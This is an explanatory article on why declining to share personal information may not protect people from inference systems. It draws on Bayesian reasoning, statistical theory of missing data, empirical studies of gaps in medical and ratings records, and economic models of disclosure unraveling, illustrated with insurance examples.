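# Withholding personal information from systems that can infer it

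## What does withholding information mean when a system can infer it?

Information privacy concerns who may obtain, keep and act on facts about a person. The most common account of it is based on control. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. *Kafka in the Age of AI* (Solove and Hartzog, 2024) traces that idea from a 1973 US government report into most privacy statutes since. American statutes generally let people see the data an organization holds on them and correct mistakes, and European statutes add rights to erase data and object to its use. Consent forms and opt-outs, which give people a way to refuse, come from the same idea, and *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) treats the cookie banner as representative of the whole approach.

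Withholding personal information limits *collection*, which means obtaining data about a person through a form, a sensor, a purchase or a website. *Inference* means estimating facts about a person from data already in hand. Someone who leaves a question about diabetes blank prevents the collection of that answer, but a company that has their pharmacy purchases may still estimate whether they have diabetes. An *inference system* is any model or procedure that makes such estimates, whether a spreadsheet formula or a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text). An *attribute* is a fact that a person can disclose or withhold and that a system may infer, such as a health condition or a home town.

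*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) gives two reasons why rules about collecting data work poorly against inference. Data that look harmless can yield a sensitive conclusion, so people cannot tell in advance what to guard. And a pattern found in many people's records applies just as well to someone whose record was not included. Solow-Niederman calls the result "information that might be about you". An inferred attribute is only a probability, and a wrong estimate can harm a person as much as a right one.

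### An insurer, an app and a customer who declines

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a health insurer that asks every applicant for *base features*, such as age and state of residence. The insurer also offers a voluntary fitness app that collects *optional features*, which are data on the customer's physical condition and may change the premium. Customers who install the app are *sharers*, and those who decline are *non-sharers*. Major health insurers in Australia already run such schemes.

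The insurer can revise its estimate of a customer's fitness when that customer declines the app. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has 1,000 customers and knows from past claims that about 300 of them are unfit. The *prior*, the probability that a customer is unfit before the insurer looks at anything particular to that customer, is then 30%. Now suppose that 80% of the unfit customers and 40% of the fit ones decline the app. The non-sharers are then 240 unfit and 280 fit people. The *posterior*, the probability that a customer is unfit after the insurer sees a piece of evidence, in this case the refusal, is 240/520, or about 46%.

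The *likelihood ratio* measures how hard the evidence pulls. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false: here 80/40, or 2. In odds, the arithmetic takes one line:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds of 3 to 7 become 6 to 7, which is 46% again. If fit and unfit customers had declined equally often, the ratio would have been 1 and the insurer would have learned nothing from the refusal.

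Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If a certain pattern of grocery shopping is three times as common among unfit people as among fit people, the odds that a non-sharer who shows it is unfit rise from 6:7 to 18:7, a probability of 72%. This calculation is valid only if declining the app and buying those groceries are unrelated among people of equal fitness. The 46% is the share of unfit people among all non-sharers, so an insurer that treated every non-sharer as unfit would misjudge 280 of 520 people.

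### Three routes to the fact that the customer kept back

Refusing to share information can itself reveal something. Leemann and colleagues point out that people who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more than people who do not, so the choice to share or not is some evidence of fitness. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) surveys how one person's privacy depends on what other people do, and one of its categories covers people who stand out by being different. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that where most people disclose, someone who does not looks suspect, and further efforts at concealment may only make that person more conspicuous. But even if only one customer in twenty declines, refusal is no evidence about fitness when fit and unfit customers decline at the same rate, because the likelihood ratio is still 1.

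Some companies have counted on this effect. Jeff Carter, an executive at a biometrics firm that was installing iris scanners across the city of León in Mexico, expected everyone to enroll eventually because "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) quotes the remark. The paper's title refers to *unraveling*, a process in which people with good news disclose it, silence comes to look worse, and more people then disclose.

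The insurer can also use other people's data to infer something about a person, even one who has never dealt with it. The economist Kasy describes this as a regression in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*. Let Y be the attribute people would rather withhold, and X the features anyone can see. A system uses data from people who disclose Y to estimate coefficients β that link X to Y, then predicts Y for everyone else as X·β. For the insurer, Y is fitness, X is age, state and choice of plan, and the people who disclose Y are the sharers.

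Kasy gives the example of employers who would like to screen out job applicants who will later have children or elderly relatives to look after. Suppose that a survey asks applicants about their family plans and protects each individual answer so well that nobody runs a risk by replying. Once enough of them have replied, an employer can predict any applicant's plans from public features, and the applicants as a group would have been better off not answering. Economists use the term *data externality* for the effect of one person's disclosure on what others can learn about someone else. Barocas and Levy show that such estimates can also draw on social ties, since friends and relatives reveal things about a person without meaning to. A collection of such estimates about someone who did not provide the information is one form of *shadow profile*. The estimates will be misleading for non-sharers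 if they differ from sharers of the same age in the same state, because the coefficients were fitted to the sharers.

The remaining route is inference from traces that the non-sharer leaves elsewhere, in shops, on websites and on the phone. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes PRIVA-SEE, a tool that uses a large language model to infer things about people from their smartphone data. Its conclusions were sometimes wrong, but they were often more accurate and more specific than those of the advertising industry's existing systems. In one case, the tool inferred a person's insurance policy number. Some conclusions were about people close to the phone's owner, so this route overlaps with inference from other people's data.

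A person can reduce this supply. California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets residents send a single deletion request to more than 650 registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. But the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, lists common exemptions, including information that the person gave a broker directly and information from public records.

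### When a refusal protects meaningfully

The insurance case shows that what a system can infer about a person is separate from what its operator is allowed to use and from how the operator treats that person. The non-sharer's refusal may well raise the insurer's estimate that the customer is unfit. But according to Leemann and colleagues, US rules let only five factors affect a health premium: location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. Many countries also forbid insurers to raise the base premium of people who do not share, but let them reward people who do. A customer without the app may then pay more than a neighbor with it, although the insurer has inferred nothing about either.

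Whether someone can *meaningfully* withhold an attribute therefore comes down to three tests.

**Accuracy.** Does refusing make the system's estimate of this person less accurate than if they had shared? It does in the invented figures. The app would have clearly shown the insurer whether the customer was fit, while the refusal leaves it with an estimate of 46%, not much better than a coin toss.

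**Treatment.** Does refusing change how the person is treated, e.g. the price, the offer or the level of suspicion? A refusal can make the system's estimate less accurate and still leave the person worse off. Suppose a fit customer declines the app because they dislike being monitored. The insurer's estimate of the probability that they are unfit rises from 30% to 46%, which is further from the truth, and the customer may be charged more as a result. Leemann and colleagues found that, unless a model's designers prevent it, the average prediction for non-sharers (an insurance quote, for instance) can be almost 20% worse than their base features justify.

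**Durability** is whether the protection still works when the inferrer improves, which can involve more than a cleverer model. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 forum post, describes three changes that cheap machine intelligence brings. People and companies record more, they can afford to process more of what they record, and they can interpret it more skillfully. The grocery pattern that took the estimate from 46% to 72% may have been in a loyalty-card database for years. If the customer was protected only because nobody had bothered to connect it with the insurance file, that protection lasts only until doing so becomes cheap.

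### Four positions

**Individual control still works.** Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026) argues that critics wrongly reduce control to notice and consent at the moment of collection. It says control should be continuous, and the law should create points at which people see their data again and can act on it. DROP does something like this. More than 550,000 Californians had signed up by the beginning of October 2026. By CalPrivacy's count, 99% of consumers had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more.

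**Refusal is futile.** Michal Kosinski, a Stanford researcher known for predicting intimate traits from photographs of faces, told the Psychology of Technology Institute in *AI, Big Data, & the End of Privacy* (2019) that others can now discover such traits quickly, cheaply and without the person's knowledge. Kosinski said "the war is lost" on privacy, but that governments should still slow the erosion and regulate what companies do with data. Opponents of the broader belief that nearly any data can reveal nearly any secret call it "privacy nihilism", as in the title of *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025).

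**Only collective rules on use can protect people.** Solove and Hartzog argue that control over one's own data doesn't solve the problem, because an AI system's decision about one person depends on data about millions of others. They want the law to restrain organizations instead, for example by imposing duties of loyalty like those a trustee owes. Kasy wants the people whose data are at stake to decide together which data an organization may collect and what goals its systems may have, perhaps through citizens' councils chosen by lot.

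**Formal guarantees can protect people.** On this view, a mathematical proof about how a system behaves can protect people in ways that vigilance and goodwill cannot. Leemann and colleagues offer such a guarantee for people who decline to share data. They define a model that gives each non-sharer the best estimate from base features alone, and prove that an insurer using it can still profit from the data that others share. The best-known guarantee is *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output of a computation, no matter how capable the inferrer is.

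## When does missing data reveal what is missing?

How much an insurer can learn from a blank answer on a form depends on why it was left blank. Statisticians have studied this since the 1970s, mainly because gaps in surveys and medical records were distorting their results.

### Three reasons for a blank

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three cases. Suppose an insurer's form asks applicants their age and whether they have diabetes. Everyone gives their age, but some leave the diabetes question blank. Let R be the pattern of answered and unanswered questions, X_obs the answers the insurer holds, and X_mis the true answers to the questions left blank. Each case is a condition on the probability of R.

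Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if this probability doesn't depend on any of the values:

P(R | X_obs, X_mis) = P(R)

If a server fault erased one in ten answers to an insurer's question about diabetes, regardless of who gave them, a blank would be equally likely from people with and without diabetes. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so the insurer would learn nothing from it about whether someone has diabetes.

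Data are *missing at random* (MAR), a rather confusing name, if the probability depends only on values that the insurer can see:

P(R | X_obs, X_mis) = P(R | X_obs)

Suppose that older applicants skip the diabetes question more often because the web form is hard to read, but that among people of the same age, those with and without diabetes skip it equally often. Among 500 younger applicants, 4% have diabetes and 10% skip the question. Among 500 older ones, 16% have diabetes and 40% skip it. People with diabetes then leave 34 of the 250 blanks, or about 14%, though they make up 10% of all applicants. An insurer that ignored age would take a blank as a hint of diabetes, but one that compared people of the same age would find no link between the two.

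Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the probability of a blank still depends on X_mis after the insurer accounts for X_obs. For example, applicants with diabetes might expect a higher premium and so decline to answer more often than other people of their age. A blank is evidence about the withheld attribute, beyond what the insurer already knows, only if the data are MNAR.

A company often wants to predict something other than the withheld attribute, such as next year's claims, and a blank can help with that even when the data are missing at random. In the example, an insurer that didn't know applicants' ages could use blanks as a rough substitute.

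### How a model uses a blank

The simplest method adds a *missingness indicator*, a variable that is 1 when an answer is missing and 0 otherwise. Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, gives the general formula. For an insurer that predicts large claims from age and diabetes, it comes to:

log-odds of a large claim = a + b₁·age + b₂·D + b₃·M

D is 1 if the applicant reports diabetes and 0 if the applicant reports not having it. If the applicant leaves the question blank, the insurer sets D to 0 and the indicator M to 1. The coefficient b₃ is the difference in the log-odds of a large claim between applicants who left the question blank and applicants of the same age who answered "no". If b₃ is 0.7, those who left it blank have about twice the odds of a large claim, since e^0.7 is about 2.

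An insurer can also pick up this signal unintentionally. If the insurer fills every blank with the average value, a flexible model can detect the repeated value and treat it as a separate category, as Kavaklı and Tek (2026) point out in *ITU-DESC*, a study of dementia risk. Their data came from UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers. Its files store "Prefer not to answer" as a number, most commonly −3, alongside the codes for real answers. Kavaklı and Tek had to remove almost four million such codes, including those for "Do not know", from 1,336 variables.

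Two older families of models describe the withheld attribute and the decision to answer together. A *selection model* starts with how common the attribute is and then describes who answers:

P(D, R) = P(D) × P(R | D)

The best-known version comes from the economist James Heckman's work on wages in the 1970s. Economists can observe a wage only for someone who has a job, and people who could earn little may be less likely to take one. Heckman used one equation for the wage and another for whether it appears in the data, and let the unexplained parts of the two equations be correlated.

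As an example of the selection form, suppose that 10% of applicants have diabetes, and that 60% of them decline to answer, compared with 20% of the others. Among 1,000 applicants, 60 people with diabetes and 180 without it decline. An applicant who declines therefore has a 60/240, or 25%, probability of having diabetes, compared with 10% for applicants overall.

A *pattern-mixture model* splits the same population the other way, into people who answer and people who don't, and describes the attribute in each group:

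P(D, R) = P(R) × P(D | R)

In the same figures, 24% of applicants are silent, and 25% of them have diabetes. The other 76% answer, and about 5% of them have it. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the pattern-mixture description makes it clearer that the insurer has no diabetes answers from the silent group.

The *pattern submodel* is a closely related method for prediction. The analyst fits one model to people who answered everything, another to people who skipped only the first question, and so on. Two optional questions give four patterns and ten give 1,024, so the method needs a lot of data. Mertens tested it on simulated patients with two partly missing variables. With 200 patients and 10% of values missing, at least 997 of 1,000 attempts to fit the full set of submodels failed. With 1,000 patients and half the values missing, between 147 and 272 failed. Someone with an unusual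 combination of refusals may therefore get some protection because few others share it, but that protection shrinks as the company's records grow.

### How many other people are silent

The 25% in the example depends heavily on how often people without diabetes decline to answer. If 55% of them declined instead of 20%, that would be 495 people, and a refusal would raise the probability of diabetes only to 60/555, or about 11%. The table varies their refusal rate and keeps everything else fixed.

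| Share of people without diabetes who decline | Silent applicants with diabetes | Silent applicants without diabetes | Probability that a silent applicant has diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 20% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 55% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 60% | 60 | 540 | 10% |

Silence protects people when many others are silent for reasons unrelated to the attribute, such as being in a hurry, disliking forms, or never giving health data to companies. A large silent group isn't enough by itself. If all 100 people with diabetes declined along with 55% of the others, the probability that someone who declined has diabetes would be 17%. This calculation assumes fixed refusal rates, but people may change their behavior once they see how others interpret silence.

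The group that matters also includes only the people whom the insurer can't otherwise tell apart from the applicant. If applicants under 40 without diabetes nearly always answer, a silent 30-year-old gains little protection from the many silent 60-year-olds. Each additional fact the insurer has about its applicants splits the silent group further.

How much missing data reveals depends partly on whether sharing is opt-out or opt-in. Under an opt-out default, a company collects the data unless the person objects. Objecting takes effort, so few people do it, and those who do tend to have a reason. Suppose that 10% of people have diabetes, and that 30% of them opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. A person who has opted out then has a 40% chance of having diabetes. Under an opt-in default, the company collects nothing until the person agrees, and most people never get around to it. If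 95% of people with diabetes and 80% of the others don't opt in, a person who hasn't shared has about a 12% chance of having diabetes. Sharing now reveals more than not sharing, since fewer than 3% of the people who agreed would have diabetes. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. Under an opt-in default, many people with nothing to hide don't share simply because they never act, so missing data reveals less about any one person.

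An opt-in default loses much of this benefit if the company can tell refusal from inaction. An app that records who pressed "No thanks" and who never opened the settings page can separate the few users whose refusal is revealing from the many whose inaction reveals little. A prompt that forces every user to choose yes or no has a similar effect, because nobody can then withhold data just by doing nothing.

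### What absence has predicted in practice

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine, where doctors decide which values get measured. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they examined whether a doctor's ordering it was associated with the patient being alive three years later. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, the order alone was associated with survival for 233 of the tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Patients who had any of the other 22 were more likely to survive. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

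Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Of the 174 tests where either the result or the timing helped predict survival, timing was the better predictor for 118. For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. The models were deliberately simple, and much of their predictive strength came from when a test was done, which a blank in the record would not reveal. Patients with no white cell count had only slightly better survival than average. Overall, 95.0% of patients survived, compared with 92.9% of those who had the test, which implies about 96%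 for those who did not.

A thin medical record can be a sign of good health. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found this pattern among 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest.

Newer studies have measured how much a model gains from such gaps. *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, published in 2026, compares models with and without missingness indicators. Its measure of performance is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5. The indicators raised AUC from 0.754 to 0.841 in one type of model, 0.740 to 0.836 in a second and 0.797 to 0.822 in a third. One useful indicator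 was whether anyone had measured AFP, a substance doctors use to look for liver cancer.

A higher AUC does not always mean better estimates of individual risk. Mertens simulated patients whose true risks were known and made the chance of a value going missing depend on the outcome. Models with missing-value indicators then separated the two outcome groups better than the true risks could, but their estimates for individuals were less accurate. When the gaps had no link to the outcome, the apparent gain vanished. Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. Using the gaps helps a company that only wants to guess who is ill, but it distorts the estimate for a patient who expects one based on age and test results.

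Missing data doesn't always carry information. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, a 2026 study of early breast cancer, found no association between missing values and five-year survival.

Hospital data depend on what doctors chose to measure, whereas UK Biobank volunteers could skip questions, which is closer to refusal. Kavaklı and Tek followed 500,410 of these volunteers for a median of 16.6 years, during which 2.27% developed dementia. Their risk score used 38 variables. Age was recorded for everyone, but each of the other 37 was missing more often among people who later developed dementia. For 33 of them, this remained true after adjustment for age, sex, education, deprivation and several other factors. Dementia was about twice as common among people with three or four missing values (3.61%) as among people with none (1.76%). The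 rate was slightly lower (3.01%) among people with five or more, most of whom simply had no blood results.

The strongest signal was a missing completion time for the second round of a memory game, in which participants matched pairs of cards. The time was missing for 10.15% of people who later developed dementia and 3.79% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A missing time raises the probability of dementia from 2.3% to about 5.9%, so roughly 94 of every 100 people without a time did not develop dementia during the study. For most variables the difference was much smaller. The study shows that unanswered items can predict illness, but it gives no separate figure for deliberate refusal because it merges refusals with "Do not know" answers and unfinished tests. Being unable to finish a memory game is different from preferring not to discuss one's moods. Kavaklı and Tek left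 the missingness patterns out of their own score because patterns specific to one research project might not hold in a clinic.

### Ratings that users chose not to give

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) shows more directly how people's choices about what to disclose can mislead a model. It reports a study of Yahoo's LaunchCast, an internet radio service whose users could rate songs from one to five. In 2006, 35,786 users each answered a survey and rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

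The random ratings gave the researchers a sample of the values that people would normally have left blank, which companies rarely have. High ratings were many times rarer in this sample than among the ratings that users had volunteered. From the ratings of 400 users who had supplied both kinds, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a song was to receive a volunteered rating, given the user's true opinion of it. The probability was 22.5% for a five-star song and 1.4% for a one-star song. Part of this gap probably reflects which songs people heard, since users could steer the service toward music they liked.

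By these estimates, users are about 16 times as likely to rate a song they would give five stars as one they would give one star, so a rating is strong evidence that the user likes the song. A missing rating is only weak evidence of dislike, since it is about 1.3 times as likely for a one-star song as for a five-star song. Users leave most songs unrated whatever they think of them.

Ignoring the pattern still caused large errors, because the system learned from an unrepresentative sample of opinions. Marlin and colleagues trained one model that assumed ratings were missing at random and another that used the estimated probabilities. On randomly chosen songs, the first model's predictions were off by an average of 1.21 stars and the second's by 0.71.

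Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested five methods on essentially the same data: about 250,000 ratings that users had chosen to give and 54,000 ratings of random songs. They trained every method only on the chosen ratings. The two methods that modeled missingness predicted ratings of random songs best, but an ordinary model beat both on songs that users had chosen to rate. A company that checked its models only against volunteered data would therefore have picked the wrong one without any sign of the mistake. The random ratings are also incomplete, because they come from users who agreed to join a study.

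### What the insurer cannot learn from the forms alone

The calculation that raised the probability of diabetes from 10% to 25% after a refusal used the refusal rates of people with and without diabetes. The insurer can't get those rates from its forms, which show only that, of 1,000 applicants, 40 report diabetes, 720 report not having it and 240 don't answer. These counts are equally consistent with 60 of the 240 having diabetes, with all 240 having it, and with about 13 having it, which would be the case if people with and without diabetes declined at the same rate.

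Statisticians say the missingness mechanism is *not identified* because different mechanisms produce exactly the same observed data. A larger sample of similar forms would only measure the same three counts more precisely, and a more powerful model fitted to them wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Kavaklı and Tek acknowledge that even their data from half a million participants can't show whether gaps depend on the missing values themselves or on other characteristics that nobody measured.

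One of three ways an insurer can get past the limit is to observe outcomes for people who stayed silent. In the insurance data that Leemann and colleagues describe, the company knows the treatment costs of both sharers and non-sharers, so it can learn what silence predicts about costs without finding out who has diabetes. Similarly, the dementia study had later diagnoses for people who had skipped questions.

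It can also obtain outside data on the withheld attribute. About 4,000 random ratings from the 400 radio users were enough to correct predictions for thousands of other people. An insurer could do the same with a small survey that nearly everyone answers, or with pharmacy records for some of the applicants who didn't answer.

The third way is to make assumptions. Heckman's model produces an answer by assuming a particular statistical shape for the unexplained parts of its two equations, and its results can be badly wrong if that shape is wrong. The radio study shows the risk. When Marlin and colleagues estimated the missingness mechanism mainly from volunteered ratings, their model inferred that almost every missing rating was a two. It still beat the model that ignored missingness, but did far worse than the version that used the random sample.

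Without any of these, the insurer can still calculate limits. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s. The share of all applicants with diabetes is

P(D) = P(D | answered) × P(answered) + P(D | silent) × P(silent)

The forms supply everything except P(D | silent), the share of silent applicants who have diabetes, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If none of them have diabetes, the total is 40 in 1,000. If all of them do, it is 280 in 1,000. The true share of all applicants therefore lies between 4% and 28%. The width of that range, 24 percentage points, equals the share of applicants who stayed silent. If the insurer assumes that silent applicants are at least as likely to have diabetes as those who answered, the lower limit rises to about 5%.

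One outside number narrows this greatly. If public health statistics show that 10% of people like these applicants have diabetes, there must be 100 cases among the 1,000. Forty of them answered, so the other 60 are among the 240 silent applicants, and the insurer can estimate that 25% of the silent group has diabetes without knowing why people refuse. If the statistics only put the share between 8% and 12%, the estimate for silent applicants is between 17% and 33%. A larger silent group also weakens the inference. With 555 silent applicants instead of 240, the same statistics would give an estimate between 7% and 14%, a range that includes the 10% the insurer started with.

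## Why can staying silent count against a person in theory?

The diabetes example assumed fixed refusal rates. But if silence raises the premium, people with nothing to hide have a reason to answer, and once they do, those who remain silent look riskier than before. Economists have studied this feedback since the late 1970s, mostly with sellers and company managers in mind, but the reasoning applies to anyone who can choose whether to prove a fact about themselves or withhold it.

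### How a silent group comes apart

W. Kip Viscusi (1978), Sanford Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom (1981) developed the basic model. A *sender* knows a fact and can prove it or stay silent, but can't fake proof. A *receiver* knows the sender has this choice and tries to estimate the fact.

Suppose that five applicants have fitness scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and that an insurer pays each of them a bonus, in dollars, equal to its best estimate of their score. The insurer knows the five scores but not which applicant has which. An applicant who proves their score receives that amount, and those who stay silent each receive the average of the silent applicants' scores.

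| Silent applicants | Bonus for silence | Who gains by proving their score |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | $60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | $40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | $30 | 40 |
| 20 | $20 | nobody |

The applicant with 60 has no reason to disclose at first, because silent applicants also get $60. Once the two best applicants have left the silent group, those who remain get only $40, so the applicant with 60 gains by disclosing. The applicant with 20 can stay silent to the end, but by then the insurer knows the score anyway. The rounds are only a way to explain the result, since applicants who thought ahead would go straight to the last row.

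The insurer pays out $300 whether everyone discloses or nobody does. Compared with universal silence, when everyone discloses, the applicant who scored 20 gets $40 less, the applicant who scored 40 gets $20 less, and the two best applicants gain those amounts. People who didn't yet know their own scores would therefore expect to gain nothing, on average, from being able to prove them. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Smith concludes that if disclosure costs anything, a company would do better to commit in advance never to disclose.

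Smith also gives a short proof that a mixed silent group can't last. Suppose silence pays some amount P. Everyone who scores more than P discloses, so only people who score P or less stay silent. Unless they all score exactly P, their average is below P and the insurer is overpaying them. The overpayment disappears only when silence pays the lowest possible score.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity a buyer orders. The salesman may conceal data or describe it vaguely, but may not lie. He can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. But a buyer who reasons correctly can't overestimate products on average, so the buyer's opinion must match the truth every time. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme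 skepticism", because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

Milgrom also had to rule out an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Neither could gain by changing course alone. But Milgrom considered this outcome unreasonable because it requires the buyer to ignore even a precise and relevant report, and a buyer who saw such a report would want to act on it.

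### What unraveling requires

The theory assumes that applicants can prove their scores for free. The insurer could not rely on an unproven claim to be fit, since everyone would make it. The theory also assumes the insurer knows that each applicant has this proof. Milgrom's model assumes an extreme version of this, in which the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know".

For silence to count against a person, the receiver must draw the right conclusion about who stays silent. Experiments have tested whether receivers do this. An insurer that kept paying silent applicants $60 out of habit would lose money, but the applicants with 20 and 40 would keep their secret at no cost.

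Finally, the theory requires that all applicants want to appear to rank high. Everyone prefers a larger bonus, but many personal facts have no such ranking. If some employers favor one religion and some another, an applicant's silence about religion does not suggest any particular answer. Smith gives the example of a company that may attract competitors if it reveals strong demand for its product, so its silence may conceal good news.

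### When proof has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosing, c. For a person, c can include a fee, the time it takes to find a document, the discomfort of being monitored, and the risk from other facts the proof reveals.

Now suppose that there are very many applicants, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the bonus again equals the insurer's best estimate. Let T be the score at which an applicant is indifferent between proving it and staying silent. Proof leaves this applicant with T − c. Silence pays the average of everyone below T, which is T/2. Setting the two equal gives

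T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If proof costs 0.1, applicants who score below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1 each. An applicant who scores 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after paying for proof. If proof costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, because even an applicant with a perfect score would have no more left than the overall average of 0.5.

The cost protects only people near the bottom, and the insurer still knows that they are near the bottom. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study costs that vary from person to person and that the receiver can't see. A silent applicant may then have a high score but strongly dislike monitoring. When costs are generally low, greater uncertainty about them makes disclosure less common. Differences in how much people value privacy can therefore protect those who stay silent, if the receiver can't tell who values it most.

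A small cost of proof may protect nobody. If proof costs $5 in the five-applicant example, the applicant with a score of 40 gets $35 by proving it, compared with $30 by staying silent alongside the applicant with 20. Only the applicant with 20 stays silent, so the insurer again learns every score. Bertomeu and colleagues prove for a broader class of models that full disclosure can still occur when disclosure is costly, as long as no sender's cost exceeds the value of what that sender has to show.

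When proving a score costs $15, what silence implies depends on who is expected to stay silent. If everyone expects only the applicant with 20 to stay silent, a silent applicant receives $20, so the applicant with 40 proves the score and keeps $25. If everyone expects both to stay silent, a silent applicant receives $30, and both stay silent. Smith shows that whenever two such outcomes are possible, no sender is worse off in the one with more silence. Here, the applicant with 20 gains $10 and the applicant with 40 gains $5.

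### When some people have no proof

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asks why managers hold back facts that would cost their companies nothing to reveal. Dye's answer is that a manager may have nothing to reveal and no way to prove it. As Jung and Kwon describe the problem in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is ignorant or hiding bad news.

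Suppose that each applicant holds proof with probability q, regardless of their score, and that proof is free. Applicants who hold it disclose if they score above some cutoff T. The silent group then contains two kinds of people. A share 1 − q of all applicants have no proof, and their average score is 1/2. A share qT hold proof of a score below T, and their average is T/2. At the cutoff, proving the score pays the same as silence:

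T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

Let s be the square root of 1 − q. Replacing 1 − q with s², and q with 1 − s², turns this into T² = s²(1 − T)². Since T lies between 0 and 1, it follows that T = s(1 − T), and therefore

T = s/(1 + s)

The cutoff is also the bonus for silence.

| Probability of holding proof (q) | Cutoff and bonus for silence | Silent applicants without proof, per 1,000 | Silent applicants with proof, per 1,000 |
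|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 500 | 207 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 | 90 |

When half of all applicants have no proof, someone with a low score can hide among them by staying silent and receive 0.41, not far below the overall average of 0.5. But when 99% have proof, 90 of every 100 silent applicants are hiding a low score. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, with the cutoff held fixed, silence is more likely to reflect concealment when the sender is more likely to be informed.

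The ten people in 1,000 who really have no proof lose the most. Their scores average 0.5, but each receives 0.09. Someone who has never owned a fitness tracker could be in this position once nearly everyone else has one.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat having no proof as having an infinite disclosure cost. So a person who would refuse to disclose any score, however much they stood to gain, protects other silent applicants just as a person with no proof does.

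### Cheaper proof and better prediction

Technology that makes proof easier lowers c, and a receiver's greater confidence that a record exists raises q. Both changes shrink the silent group. In the cost model, cutting c from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the silent group from 20% of applicants to 2%. In Dye's model, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it from about 32% to 10%.

People also have less room to disclose selectively when the receiver can process more information. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. The operator of an inference system that can read an entire medical or driving record can ask for everything and treat any gap as deliberate.

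Better prediction, by contrast, shrinks the penalty for silence. Suppose q is 0.9 and an insurer knows only that applicants' scores run from 0 to 1. It then assigns a silent applicant a score of 0.24, which is 0.26 below the average. If the insurer can already tell from other data that the applicant scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the same calculation within that range gives about 0.65, only 0.05 below the average of 0.7. Smith derives a similar result for scores that follow a bell curve, where the penalty shrinks in proportion to the receiver's uncertainty but the share of people who disclose stays the same.

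If proof also costs something, good prediction can stop disclosure altogether. Suppose scores are known to lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and proof costs 0.1. Even the best applicant would be left with 0.7 after paying for proof, the same as for staying silent. Everyone can then stay silent without penalty, but they keep little secret because the insurer already knows each score to within 0.1.

Two papers apply disclosure theory to AI, treating AI companies as the ones who decide what to disclose. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) examines markets in which buyers can't easily tell good AI systems from bad ones. It notes that unraveling is often incomplete in practice and that developers can choose which benchmark results to publish. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies may gain more from making their systems seem trustworthy than from making their output easy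 to verify.

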